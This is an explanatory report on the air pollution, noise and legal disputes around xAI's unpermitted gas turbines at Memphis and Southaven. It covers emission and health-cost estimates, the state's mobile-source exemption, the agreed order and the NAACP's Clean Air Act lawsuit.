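The opponents' main figures for Southaven are estimates of potential to emit. Engineers calculate these by multiplying the fuel a turbine burns in an hour at full output by the pollution per unit of fuel, then by the 8,760 hours in a year. Legal limits on hours or emissions would lower the estimates, but the turbines had no permit that set such limits.

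Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* reports that the 27 turbines at issue when the NAACP sued could emit more than 1,700 tons of NOx a year, along with up to 180 tons of fine particles, 500 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of formaldehyde. The plant is half a mile from the nearest homes and a mile from an elementary school.

At full output, the plant would pass the 250-ton threshold in about 54 days, so the NOx estimate would have to be very wrong to change the legal conclusion.

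The estimates are a less reliable guide to how much pollution xAI actually released. Thermal drone footage by the newsroom Floodlight shows unpermitted turbines running in January 2026, but not at what load. The estimates also vary widely with the assumptions made about the turbines. The Next Web's account of the estimate for 30 turbines gave 4,000 tons of carbon monoxide, eight times Earthjustice's figure for 27. The six large turbines xAI added in March 2026 might explain part of the gap. Differences in load might too, because a turbine usually emits much more carbon monoxide when it runs well below full load. The two NOx estimates are closer, at nearly 2,500 and 1,700 tons.

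xAI could settle much of this by publishing its fuel use and operating hours. In February 2026 Cohen (2026), the member of Congress for Memphis, wrote to the company asking for more transparency about the environmental footprint of its data centers.

### Who lives downwind

By July 2026 xAI had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2 without federal air permits, according to *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (Disha Raychaudhuri and Valerie Volcovici, Reuters, 2026). The count comes from communications between regulators and xAI's representatives. The article concludes that Black communities are the most affected by the pollution. *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (Pakistan Today, 2026) adds that these communities are on both sides of the state line.

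Michael Cork, a Harvard-trained environmental health scientist, reached a similar conclusion about the permanent plant that xAI has proposed for the same site, in a separate analysis for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC). The largest increases in fine particles would be in Whitehaven and Westwood in Tennessee, and in Horn Lake and Southaven in Mississippi, according to SELC's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). Cork described the people most affected as having lower incomes and high rates of asthma in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*.

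The disparity around Southaven comes from who lives near the plant, not from Cork's method. When he and Francesca Dominici studied a proposed data center in Remington, Virginia, they found that the most exposed residents were 83% white and had higher incomes than the national average.

These analyses show who would receive the most additional pollution. They do not measure illness, and the same exposure can do more harm to someone with asthma than to a healthy neighbor.

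### From tons of exhaust to millions of dollars

Cork's study estimated that the 41 permanent turbines xAI wanted to install at the Southaven plant would cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year. It did not estimate the damage from the unpermitted turbines already running, though news coverage can easily give the impression that the $44 million figure refers to them. SELC commissioned the study from EmPower Analytics Group, the consulting firm that Cork and Dominici founded, and released it the day before Mississippi's permit hearing in February 2026.

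*Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Remington Tech Park Facility* (Cork and Dominici, 2026), the firm's later Virginia report, sets out every step of the method. The Southaven study probably followed the same steps, since it produced the same kinds of results.

Cork and Dominici took Remington's yearly emissions from the permit application: 30 tons of fine particles, 75 of NOx, 57 of ammonia and smaller amounts of other gases. Selective catalytic reduction removes most of the NOx, but it uses ammonia, and a little escapes up the stack. In the air, the ammonia can combine with NOx and sulfur dioxide to form more particles.

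The next step is to calculate where the pollution goes. A model named InMAP does this using long-term weather patterns, treating the plant as one stack with a given height, temperature and exhaust speed. It also calculates how gases turn into particles on the way. AERMOD, the EPA's preferred model for permits, is better at predicting concentrations close to a stack but does not simulate this chemistry. InMAP produces a map of the increase in average fine particles over a year, which does not show the hours or days when pollution is worst.

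To estimate exposure, Cork and Dominici combine the map with census data. They weight each area by its population, so that a crowded neighborhood counts for more than an empty field:

average exposure = sum of (people in each area × increase there) ÷ total people

The link from dose to response comes from COBRA, a screening tool that the EPA developed for quick estimates of the effects of air pollution. Its formulas draw on large studies that compare death and illness rates among people who breathe different amounts of fine particles. For deaths, the usual form is:

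extra deaths = population × normal death rate × (1 − e^(−β × increase in particles))

Cork's study found that particle pollution could rise by 0.5 µg/m³ in some communities near Southaven. If an additional 10 µg/m³ raises the death rate by 7%, which is within the range of large American studies, the death rate in those communities would rise by about 0.34%. If 900 of every 100,000 people die in a normal year, that would mean about three more deaths per 100,000. This estimate is consistent with the Southern Environmental Law Center's comparison of the added risk to that of being killed by a drunk driver.

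COBRA finally converts the health effects into money. Deaths account for more than 90% of the total in Virginia, where 1.5 to 2.8 deaths a year correspond to $23 million to $40 million, or roughly $15 million each. Economists get such values from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $150 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $15 million in total to prevent one expected death. At that rate, the Southaven estimate of $44 million, which is not a total of medical bills, corresponds to about two or three deaths a year.

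COBRA also does its own simplified dispersion calculation, which the EPA's *COBRA User Manual* (2025) describes in an appendix. The Virginia report uses InMAP for local maps and COBRA to estimate deaths and dollar costs across the contiguous United States. If Cork used the two models the same way for Southaven, part of the $30 million to $44 million represents harm to people far from Memphis.

The range understates the real uncertainty. In Virginia, each range holds emissions fixed and varies the assumed health effects. If the plant emitted half as much, the damage would fall by about half, from $25–42 million to $12–21 million. Cork, quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, says the earlier steps are difficult too, because researchers often lack data on how much a plant runs and must choose a suitable model for where its pollution goes.

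The fine-particle tonnage used for Southaven looks surprisingly low. SELC's summary gives nearly 20 tons of fine particles a year for 41 turbines, plus hundreds of tons of gases that form more. The county's permit for Colossus 1 allows 73 tons of particles from only 15 turbines. Yet the 0.5 figure for the worst-affected communities looks high. The Remington analysis, which used 30 tons of direct particles, found no census tract with an increase above 0.1 µg/m³. Southaven's plant would emit more of the other gases and is close to more people, which may account for much of the difference, but the tonnage behind the 0.5 figure is worth checking before relying on it.

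SELC paid for the study, which is a reason to examine its assumptions, but its methods are standard. The study is good evidence that the permanent plant would impose a health cost, probably in the tens of millions of dollars a year if it emits close to what its permit allows. It is not precise enough to show whether that cost is nearer $20 million or $50 million.

### Why the results can all be right

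Most of the apparent contradictions disappear when the findings are set beside the turbines and pollutants they cover.

| Evidence | Turbines | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite analysis in TIME | Those at Colossus 1 after June 2024 | Nitrogen dioxide in the air column, average and peak |
| The city's tests in *Memphis air testing* | Those running at Colossus 1 on two days in June 2025 | Ten pollutants at three places, averaged over 10 to 13 hours |
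| Model by Jia and colleagues | 15 at Colossus 1, from the permit application | Calculated concentrations in two neighborhoods |
| Estimate by Earthjustice | 27 without permits at Southaven | Tons a year at full output |
| Cork's study for the Southern Environmental Law Center | 41 proposed for Southaven | Calculated yearly exposure to fine particles and its cost |

A plant can have a large potential to emit and still cause only a small average increase in pollution at any one house. Its hot exhaust rises, the wind spreads it over a wide area, and it reaches a particular street only when the wind blows that way. If a plume raised nitrogen dioxide over a street by 60% for one hour in twenty, the yearly average would rise by 3%. This is how peaks can rise sharply while averages change little, as in Fu and Sun's results.

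Ozone measurements near the plant are even harder to interpret. Turbines do not emit ozone directly; it forms when sunlight breaks up nitrogen dioxide and the freed oxygen atom joins ordinary oxygen. Fresh exhaust also contains nitric oxide, which destroys ozone, so ozone levels can fall beside a turbine and rise hours later, miles downwind. SELC was right that the city should have tested for ozone, since it is the region's best-documented air problem. But a sampler under the stairs of a church in Boxtown might have shown less ozone because of xAI's exhaust, and the city could have misread that as a sign of cleaner air.

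Meeting an air standard does not rule out harm. Jaricus Whitlock, the head of MDEQ's air division, said that the permanent Southaven plant can comply with all air quality standards if it follows its permit, the Memphis Flyer reported. Cork's estimate doesn't depend on any violation. Studies of more than 60 million Medicare patients have found health effects from fine particles at levels below the federal limits, and researchers have not identified a level at which the risk disappears. A small increase in risk for each person can add up to several deaths across a large population.

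The air measurements near Colossus 1 cannot show how xAI's turbines in Southaven affected air quality there. xAI began running those turbines around August 2025, after Memphis's tests and in the same month that TIME published the satellite results.

### Claims that hold up and claims that need monitors

There is strong evidence that both sites could emit large amounts of pollution. A representative of the Greater Memphis Chamber, which has defended xAI, told MLK50 in June 2025 that the temporary turbines at Colossus 1 lacked the emissions technology planned for the permanent ones. There is also good evidence that the proposed plant would most affect neighborhoods with poor air and high rates of illness.

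The city's tests are reasonable evidence that carbon monoxide was not a danger at the places and times sampled, but they cannot show that xAI's turbines had no effect on Boxtown. Austin Dalgo, a physician who works in South Memphis, told TIME after seeing the satellite results that the turbines had caused a public health crisis, which also goes beyond the evidence. He sees many patients with breathing problems and suspects that nitrogen oxides are making those problems worse. This is plausible, but the area had many such patients before xAI came, and nobody has compared their number with what it would have been without the turbines.

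Individual cases are even harder to judge. Alexis Humphreys, who had held up her inhaler at the permit hearing, had her first severe asthma attack in 15 years in July 2025. By then xAI was shutting down the last temporary turbines. The attack could have been related to their exhaust, ozone on a hot day, another factory or none of these.

The two sides also disagree about whether the region meets the federal ozone standard. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *MS Air Quality Report 2025* (2026) describes the state as in attainment, the legal term for meeting the standards. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC, 2026) says that metropolitan Memphis, which includes Southaven, is failing the standard for smog. Part of the disagreement is legal, because attainment is an EPA designation that can remain in place after monitors begin to show too much ozone. SELC asked the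 EPA in June 2025 to change Shelby County's designation. It also argues that Mississippi's own rules required xAI to obtain offsets, meaning cuts in pollution from other nearby sources, and that xAI's modeling failed to show that the new plant would not harm air quality.

Only sustained monitoring can show how much xAI adds to the pollution people breathe. Pollitt recommended measuring pollution and wind over an extended period to see whether pollution rises when the air comes from the turbines. Shortly after the city's tests, MCAP announced a $250,000 project to do this with sensors at residents' homes, and TIME reported that there were nine. According to MLK50, the sensors are 80–90% as accurate as the EPA's, and MCAP planned to place others at Shelby Farms, a park elsewhere in the city, for comparison. The Health Department had separately received $411,000 from the EPA for a monitoring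 station in South Memphis.

Such a network can track pollution from the 15 permitted turbines, and a similar one in Southaven could do the same for the much larger plant there. New monitoring cannot supply the missing year of data for Colossus 1, because the temporary turbines went out of use within two weeks of MCAP's announcement.

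## The Southaven power plant for Colossus 2

On July 29, 2025, thirteen days after an xAI affiliate bought the old power plant site in Southaven, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) sent a letter assuring MZX Tech, the xAI subsidiary that runs the plant, that its turbines there needed no air permit. The first three turbines arrived on August 1. In Memphis, by contrast, xAI had apparently started its turbines before the county took any position on them.

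Gaffney writes in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that the plant burns its gas in Mississippi and sends the electricity to Tennessee. Memphis residents who breathe the exhaust therefore have to take their objections to officials in Mississippi, where they cannot vote.

### A year for each turbine

The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a later agreement between the state and MZX Tech, sets out the terms of the letter. MDEQ would treat a turbine as a "mobile source" if it stayed on its trailer and left within twelve months. The agency relied on a rule in Mississippi's implementation plan, the EPA-approved rules the state uses to carry out the Clean Air Act. It also asked the company to reduce NOx and fine particle emissions with whatever equipment was available for portable turbines, and MZX Tech did so.

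The one-year period ran separately for each turbine, so xAI could keep the plant running well past August 2026 by bringing in new ones. In May 2026, MDEQ said the company did not have to notify it when adding turbines (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). When asked whether there was any limit on the number, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation".

By then the EPA had contradicted Mississippi's reading. In its rule of January 15, 2026, the agency warned that exempting such machines could leave them with no emission standards to meet. xAI kept running the plant after the EPA restated its position. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reported that thermal drone footage taken nearly two weeks after the rule showed 15 of the site's 27 turbines running. State records also showed that xAI had used 18 of the turbines since at least November, so the plant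 was in regular use.

Bruce Buckheit, the former EPA enforcement official who had criticized the exemption at Colossus 1, called this a violation of the law and said he would have expected at least a stop-work order. MDEQ replied that the turbines were exempt under state law and that the federal rule had not changed this. The EPA would not discuss the site and referred Floodlight to local authorities. Because the EPA deferred to the state, opponents had little chance of stopping the turbines except in court.

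### A permit for 41 turbines, then 42 more without one

On March 10, 2026, the Mississippi Environmental Quality Permit Board voted unanimously to let MZX Tech build 41 permanent turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The board issued a preconstruction permit for a major source, after the stricter review that SELC thought xAI should have faced at Colossus 1. The Mississippi Free Press reported that xAI must install pollution controls and model its emissions to show that they will not violate air quality standards. Brent Mayo, the xAI executive whom the crowd had booed in Memphis, told the board that the permit went beyond what the law required.

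The board met in Jackson, nearly three hours from Southaven, on an election day. It had refused calls to move the meeting, according to the NAACP (2026). Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reported that no community member spoke for the project. KeShaun Pearson came from Memphis to object that the board was rushing, since the public hearing in Southaven had been only three weeks earlier.

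The permanent turbines were supposed to replace the 27 temporary ones. Instead, two weeks after the vote, xAI began adding temporary turbines again. It brought in 42 between March 24 and July 15, one more than the number it had a permit to build. The dates come from an inventory attached to the agreed order, which MZX Tech supplied. The public learned of the growth more slowly, from several sources:

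| Date | Turbines | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | The company's inventory |
| January 2026 | 27 | xAI's public statement, matching the inventory |
| March 25, 2026 | 33 | The company's inventory |
| May 2026 | 46 | Reporting by Rozier |
| July 14, 2026 | 59 | Regulators' emails with xAI's representatives, reported by Reuters |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | The company's inventory |

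The figures from May and July 14 were out of date almost immediately. By the inventory's dates, the plant had 45 turbines on May 1, 51 a day later, and 67 on the day that Reuters reported 59. xAI's own figure of 27 dated from January and was correct at that time, though The Next Web described 59 as twice what the company had admitted. xAI did not hide the turbines from the state, since it sent MDEQ updated lists, the last on June 12. But it added them without prior notice and left the public to find out from journalists.

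The 69 turbines had a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, which Gaffney compares to the demand of more than 1.4 million homes. In March, the site had 27 turbines with a capacity of about 576 megawatts. The temporary plant's capacity had tripled in four months and was about one and a half times that of the permanent plant that would replace it.

Only 14 of the 69 turbines had selective catalytic reduction. They were the smallest and provided 13% of the capacity. The other 55 relied on injections of purified water, which cool the flame so that less NOx forms but usually leave far more NOx in the exhaust than a catalyst does. In a statement to SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network, xAI said its mobile turbines used "advanced emission control technology", which describes the 14 much better than the 55.

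### The agreed order

MDEQ and MZX Tech finalized the agreed order on July 30, 2026. xAI may not bring in more temporary turbines and must retire each existing one by a fixed date, with the last deadline on July 14, 2027. It must also report removals every two weeks. MDEQ agreed that running the turbines without permits had not violated Mississippi's rules.

The order also allows 13 turbines to stay longer than twelve months, three of them for a total of 17 months. xAI had asked for the extension because suppliers were late with the permanent turbines. In granting it, MDEQ waived the twelve-month limit it had set as a condition of the exemption. MDEQ argued that these turbines all have catalysts and can meet the limits in the permanent permit. If xAI would otherwise have replaced them with turbines that use only water to control emissions, the extension probably reduced pollution.

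That defense relies on manufacturers' specifications. The order requires xAI to begin testing the exhaust of the 14 turbines with catalysts within 60 days, but it requires no tests of the other 55, which have weaker controls and provide most of the capacity.

SELC complained that the two sides had negotiated in secret and called the order "a stark reversal" of xAI's promise to run its turbines for one year, the Memphis Flyer reported. The order does reverse that promise for the 13 turbines with extensions, while the others may stay only twelve months each, as the 2025 letter provided. But a neighbor who heard in August 2025 that the turbines were temporary could reasonably have expected them to be gone a year later.

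xAI had removed 11 turbines by the end of August, according to *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026). The schedule required 11 removals by then and requires no more until December 17. If xAI has kept exactly to the schedule, 58 turbines with a capacity of almost 1,500 megawatts remain without air permits in early December 2026. Another 16 are due to be removed by the end of the year, leaving 42.

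The permanent plant still has its permit. SELC appealed the permit in April on behalf of the NAACP, Southaven's Safe and Sound Coalition, and Young, Gifted & Green, as the NAACP announced. The Permit Board heard the appeal on November 9 and 10 and upheld its decision, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

Shortly before that hearing, the federal judge in the NAACP's lawsuit found that MDEQ had misread the exemption for the temporary turbines. MDEQ responded that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it. It promised to align its policies with the law after the litigation ended, though the last temporary turbine may be gone by then.

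MDEQ has been stricter about water. Companies need a permit before they begin construction, to keep rain from washing debris and chemicals off the site. *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that at a meeting in July 2026, the agency realized MZX Tech had already started building on land where it was still seeking these permits. Inspectors visited the next day and confirmed it. One of the sites is for MACROHARDRR, a $20 billion data center, where work appeared to have begun around the start of the year. The last construction stormwater permit there had expired in 2023.

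xAI told investors that it could owe up to $6.1 million and that it was cooperating with the state. At the maximum fine of $25,000 a day, that would correspond to 244 days of violations, perhaps divided between two sites. If MDEQ's account is right, this episode is clearer evidence about xAI's conduct than the turbines are. The company had no letter exempting it from the water permits. It applied for them and had begun building before it got them.

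### The noise

People in Southaven have complained about the turbines' noise since the summer of 2025. Residents of Colonial Hills, a mixed-income neighborhood near the plant, compare it to jet engines. Taylor Logsdon told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake. She bought her house for $79,000, pays about $500 a month on her mortgage and doesn't think the family could afford to move. Another resident, Ervin Laws, told Reuters that he could do nothing about the noise because Musk had more money than he did.

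Krystal Polk, who has asthma, had planned to retire to a family home across the street from the plant. She first learned of xAI when black fences went up. She told Floodlight that she has since emptied the house because of the noise and pollution.

Southaven's mayor, Darren Musselwhite, who supports xAI's investment, said in November 2025 that the company had assured him it would fix any noise problem within days. Just before the February hearing, reporters for Mississippi Today (2026) could still clearly hear a hum near homes less than a mile away. xAI also built a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney found that it did little to muffle the drone. That would be expected if the sound is mostly low-pitched, because low-pitched sound bends over barriers more easily than high-pitched sound.

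These accounts do not establish how loud the plant is at a given house, which would take measurements over many nights. But journalists from two publications heard the noise themselves, months apart, and xAI has not denied that it exists. In July 2026 the company promised more sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines, and said it regularly changed how it ran the plant to reduce noise. In October, with lawsuits pending, it offered to buy homes near its Southaven sites, according to Mississippi Today.

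### The residents' class action

Residents near the plant sued in federal court in June 2026, two months after the NAACP did. They accuse three companies led by Musk of creating a public nuisance with generator noise from three AI data centers, according to Law360's *Residents Ask To Drop SpaceX From Data Center Noise Suit*. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something everyone in a community is entitled to, such as quiet at night.

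This claim does not depend on the argument over mobile sources, so the residents could win even if the turbines never needed an air permit. A permit for the exhaust would also not by itself make the noise reasonable. The residents are more likely to have difficulty suing as a group. They have proposed a class action on behalf of other Mississippi residents in the same position, and a judge must first agree that the claims have enough in common. The companies could object that the noise varies from house to house with distance, wind and wall thickness.

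In August 2026 the plaintiffs told the court that they would accept SpaceX's removal from the case. That left the other two companies as defendants.

### Southaven and Boxtown

MCAP already had lawyers and had won an earlier campaign when xAI arrived, while opponents of the Southaven plant had to start from nothing. One of their organizers, Shannon Samsa, is a physician assistant who had hoped to raise a family in Southaven. She helped collect more than 1,000 signatures on a petition to shut down the plant. Jason Haley, who lives in the neighborhood beside it, told the permit board that residents could reach xAI only through their mayor.

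Boxtown is mostly Black, while Floodlight describes Southaven as a diverse suburb. The plant also has neighbors across the state line in Tennessee, where about 94% of the people living within five miles of it are Black, according to The Next Web. Memphis votes heavily Democratic, and DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, votes Republican. The mayors of both cities welcomed xAI, but residents in both organized against it.

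Residents of Boxtown and Southaven have overlapping but different complaints. People in Boxtown object to another source of pollution in a place that already had many, and to a long record of officials ignoring them. Most of the Southaven residents quoted in the press say their quiet suburb became loud within weeks, and that they can no longer enjoy their homes or afford to leave them. Quieter turbines or a fair price for a house might satisfy some people in Southaven but would do little for those in Boxtown.

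Still, the two groups have worked together. Justin J. Pearson, now a Tennessee state representative, spoke at the February hearing in Southaven. In its comments on the draft permit, the NAACP linked the year of organizing in Memphis to the newer complaints from DeSoto County and argued that the two places share the same air. A Memphis environmental justice group and a Southaven residents' group then took the same side in the appeal, although their cities differ in racial makeup and party.

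Musk announced two more data centers for Southaven in late October 2026. On November 3, voters in many parts of the United States rejected data center projects, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026).

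## The NAACP lawsuit and the federal government's attempts to end it

On February 13, 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference sent xAI a *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), addressed to Elon Musk, among others. The Act requires 60 days' notice before most citizen suits. During that period, xAI got no air permits for the temporary turbines in Southaven and added six more. On April 14, the first day they could, the two groups sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in northern Mississippi.

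The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) contains three claims. The first is that xAI built and ran a stationary source of pollution without the permits that Mississippi requires for such sources, whatever their size. The second is that the plant was large enough to be a major source, so xAI also needed the stricter preconstruction permit and the best available pollution controls. The third is that the plant's potential formaldehyde emissions were high enough to bring it under a separate set of federal limits, tests and monitoring requirements.

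The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and proper controls. It also wants civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which would go almost entirely to the US Treasury. The maximum penalty for a single violation lasting from August 1, 2025, when the first turbines arrived, to early December 2026 would be about $61 million, though a judge can impose much less.

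### The request for an injunction and the order of events

On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that without the injunction it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the injunction would serve the public interest.

The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites xAI's own modeling as evidence of harm. In that modeling, MZX Tech projected that the permanent plant, emitting about 425 tons of NOx a year, would exceed the "significant impact levels" used in permitting as far as 20 kilometers away. The 33 temporary turbines then on the site could emit about 2,508 tons a year, nearly six times as much. Regulators use these levels to decide whether a plant needs closer study. Exceeding one shows that the exhaust could noticeably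 affect neighborhoods well beyond the site, but not that the air was unhealthy.

The lawyers also wrote that the next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons of NOx in its latest reporting year. This comparison is less fair because it sets the xAI plant's potential emissions at full output against another plant's actual emissions.

The federal government then entered the case on xAI's side. In October, headlines reported that it was suing the NAACP, but it had filed a claim inside the existing lawsuit, not a new one. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, gives the order of the filings, which fits the court documents:

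| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 15 | xAI moves to dismiss the lawsuit. The Justice Department asks to join the case and dismiss it. |
| August | Judge Debra Brown tells the parties that she intends to refuse the department's request. The government appeals to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. |
| October 19 | Brown lets the government join the case but refuses to let it end the case. The NAACP's lawyers announce the ruling the next day. |
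| October 23 | The government files its claim against the NAACP. |
| October 30 | Brown denies xAI's motion to dismiss. |

Brown had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24, but the request was still undecided on October 24, according to Moltzen. Earthjustice's list of case developments runs to October 30 and includes no decision. xAI has therefore been free to run the turbines while the two sides have argued over whether the case can go ahead.

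### When a turbine on a trailer is stationary

The main legal question is whether xAI's turbines are "mobile sources". Mississippi's implementation plan requires a permit for new stationary sources but lists fifteen exclusions, such as recreational heaters and equipment for preparing food in shops. Another covers mobile sources, a term the plan does not define. MDEQ relied on this exclusion in its July 2025 letter to xAI.

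The NAACP's lawyers turned to federal definitions to fill the gap. Their argument has three steps:

1. Under EPA regulations, a mobile source is a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine.
2. The turbines do not propel themselves or carry anything, so they are not vehicles. They could only be nonroad engines.
3. Turbines that can burn at least 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour cannot be nonroad engines, for the reason SELC had given in Memphis: even on trailers, they are subject to the federal standards for new stationary sources.

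The Southaven turbines are far above the threshold. The smallest generate 13 megawatts each. Even at 100% efficiency, which no engine can reach, each would burn about 44 million Btu of fuel an hour.

A portable diesel generator can count as a nonroad engine if it stays in one place for no more than a year, which is probably where MDEQ's twelve-month limit came from. But a turbine above the size threshold cannot be a nonroad engine, even if it is portable and stays only briefly.

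Mississippi's plan also has no exclusion for temporary sources. It lets the state's Permit Board issue a single permit for several locations to a facility that will be at a site only temporarily. This provision would have little purpose if temporary sources needed no permit.

The NAACP also disputed that the plant was temporary in any practical sense. Each turbine is almost 100 feet long or longer, weighs more than 200,000 pounds and stands on a concrete pad. xAI had connected the turbines to gas, water and power lines and installed 17 transformers. Since xAI could replace each turbine when its year ran out, the NAACP's lawyers warned of "perpetual exemptions on an installment plan". Mississippi forbade xAI to bring in more temporary turbines, but only after the NAACP sued.

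### The EPA's position in January 2026

The EPA revised its performance standards for turbines a month before the NAACP sent its notice. In *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), the agency wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources rather than nonroad engines, and that a turbine on a trailer can "still be considered stationary".

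The new rule's category for temporary turbines is easy to confuse with the exemption that xAI claimed. According to an EPA fact sheet (2026), the category covers small and medium turbines that stay in place for no more than 24 months. If a turbine stays longer, the agency will treat it as if it had never been temporary. The category affects which emission standards a turbine must meet, but it does not make a stationary turbine mobile or remove the need for a preconstruction permit.

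The EPA suggested that it might later regulate portable turbines as nonroad engines because it believes turbines may be "a kind of internal combustion engine," according to the law firm Clark Hill. Under such a rule, portable turbines would no longer need preconstruction permits. But Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* explains that companies cannot use this exemption until the EPA has written emission standards and certification requirements for portable turbines. Trinity is xAI's own consultant and sent Mississippi regular updates on the Southaven turbines.

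### Judge Brown's ruling on xAI's motion

xAI gave three reasons for dismissing the lawsuit, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* summarizes. It argued that the NAACP lacked standing, that Mississippi had already classed the turbines as mobile, and that the Clean Air Act's provision for citizen suits was unconstitutional.

The second argument has some force as a matter of fairness, since a company can reasonably give weight to a written assurance from its regulator. But MDEQ's letter was only two paragraphs, came four days after xAI's request, and cited no rule that exempts temporary sources. The NAACP also pointed out that liability under the Clean Air Act does not depend on intent. xAI's reliance on the state therefore matters more to the size of a penalty than to whether the company broke the law.

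Brown accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. But she held that the state's view did not bind the court. She applied the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts and concluded that the turbines are not mobile sources.

This is the better reading. The strongest objection is that a state should be free to interpret an undefined term in its own plan, but the plan became enforceable as federal law once the EPA approved it, and it must be at least as strict as the federal requirements. If a state could call a 200,000-pound turbine mobile because of its trailer, it could exempt a large power plant from those requirements without the EPA's approval.

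Brown also held that the NAACP had statutory standing, meaning that the Clean Air Act authorizes it to bring these claims, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. The Act lets private parties sue over violations of an "emission standard or limitation", which it defines to include requirements to obtain a permit. It separately lets them sue anyone who builds a major source without a preconstruction permit.

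The Constitution also requires a plaintiff to show an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. An organization needs only one member who meets this requirement. The NAACP described one member, a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the plant and wears earplugs at night because of the turbines. Another member, Stephanie Norvell, worries about gardening and having guests on her deck because she and her husband are cancer survivors with heart conditions. The Fifth Circuit has accepted that breathing polluted air is itself an injury, so neither woman has to prove that the exhaust made her ill.

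xAI's constitutional argument was that only the executive branch may enforce federal law. Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and a related principle, the private nondelegation doctrine, limits Congress's ability to hand government power to private parties. Brown found no violation of either. She reasoned that people who bring citizen suits act in their own names and seek to remedy harm to themselves, so they are not using the government's power.

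The penalties go to the Treasury, but the Supreme Court held in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) that such penalties can still help a polluter's neighbors by deterring further violations. The Justice Department acknowledged in its filing that this decision binds Brown, but reserved the right to challenge it on appeal.

An appeal could seriously threaten the lawsuit. The department noted that in a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight Fifth Circuit judges warned that citizen suits could usurp the executive branch's role. Seven others saw no constitutional problem, partly because the government supported that suit. In the xAI case, the government opposes the plaintiffs.

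Brown has not found that xAI violated the Clean Air Act. When a defendant asks to have a case dismissed, the judge generally assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would justify a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) stresses that the ruling only lets the case go forward. The NAACP still has to prove what xAI installed, when it ran the turbines and how much they could emit.

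Still, the ruling rejects xAI's main legal defense, and much of the evidence comes from xAI's side. For example, Trinity told MDEQ in December 2025 that the first 18 turbines were operational. Unless a higher court disagrees with Brown about mobile sources, xAI will probably struggle to avoid a finding that it needed permits.

### The government's claim that it can end the lawsuit

The U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to let the federal government join the case as a plaintiff so that it could drop the whole case (*The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, 2026). The Clean Air Act allows the government to join any citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time", and federal court rules allow a plaintiff to withdraw a case before the defendant has answered the complaint. The department argued that these two rights together allowed the government to dismiss the NAACP's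 claims without the NAACP's consent and without a judge reviewing its reasons. But plaintiffs normally use the court rule to withdraw only their own claims.

More broadly, the department argued that the government should decide when to enforce the law. Regulators often accept less than the maximum penalty or decide a case is not worth bringing. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation*, a 1987 water pollution case, the Supreme Court warned that this discretion would mean little if private groups could demand whatever the government had chosen to give up. The department considered the NAACP's suit a more extreme case because the government wanted no penalty or injunction at all.

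However, Congress had specified that government enforcement can prevent a citizen suit only if federal or state officials bring their own case and prosecute it diligently. Moltzen reports that Brown relied on this provision in her October 19 ruling. The EPA had brought no case against xAI. Brown concluded that the government could take part in the lawsuit but could not end it. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) notes that this left the question of xAI's liability open.

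Brown's ruling does not require the government to sue anyone, so the department was not quite right to object that it would lose its freedom not to act. It had argued that it would have to prosecute xAI to stop someone else from doing so. But it can stay out of the case, or join and explain why it thinks the NAACP should lose.

The False Claims Act lets private parties sue in the government's name over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered. It also expressly allows the government to take control of such a case, which the Clean Air Act does not. The NAACP argued that the texts of the two laws are materially different, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

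In 1990, Congress considered and rejected a proposal to let the EPA take over claims for penalties in citizen suits and end the private plaintiff's claims. Brown gave this little weight because she thought it showed, at most, that some members of Congress believed the EPA did not already have this power.

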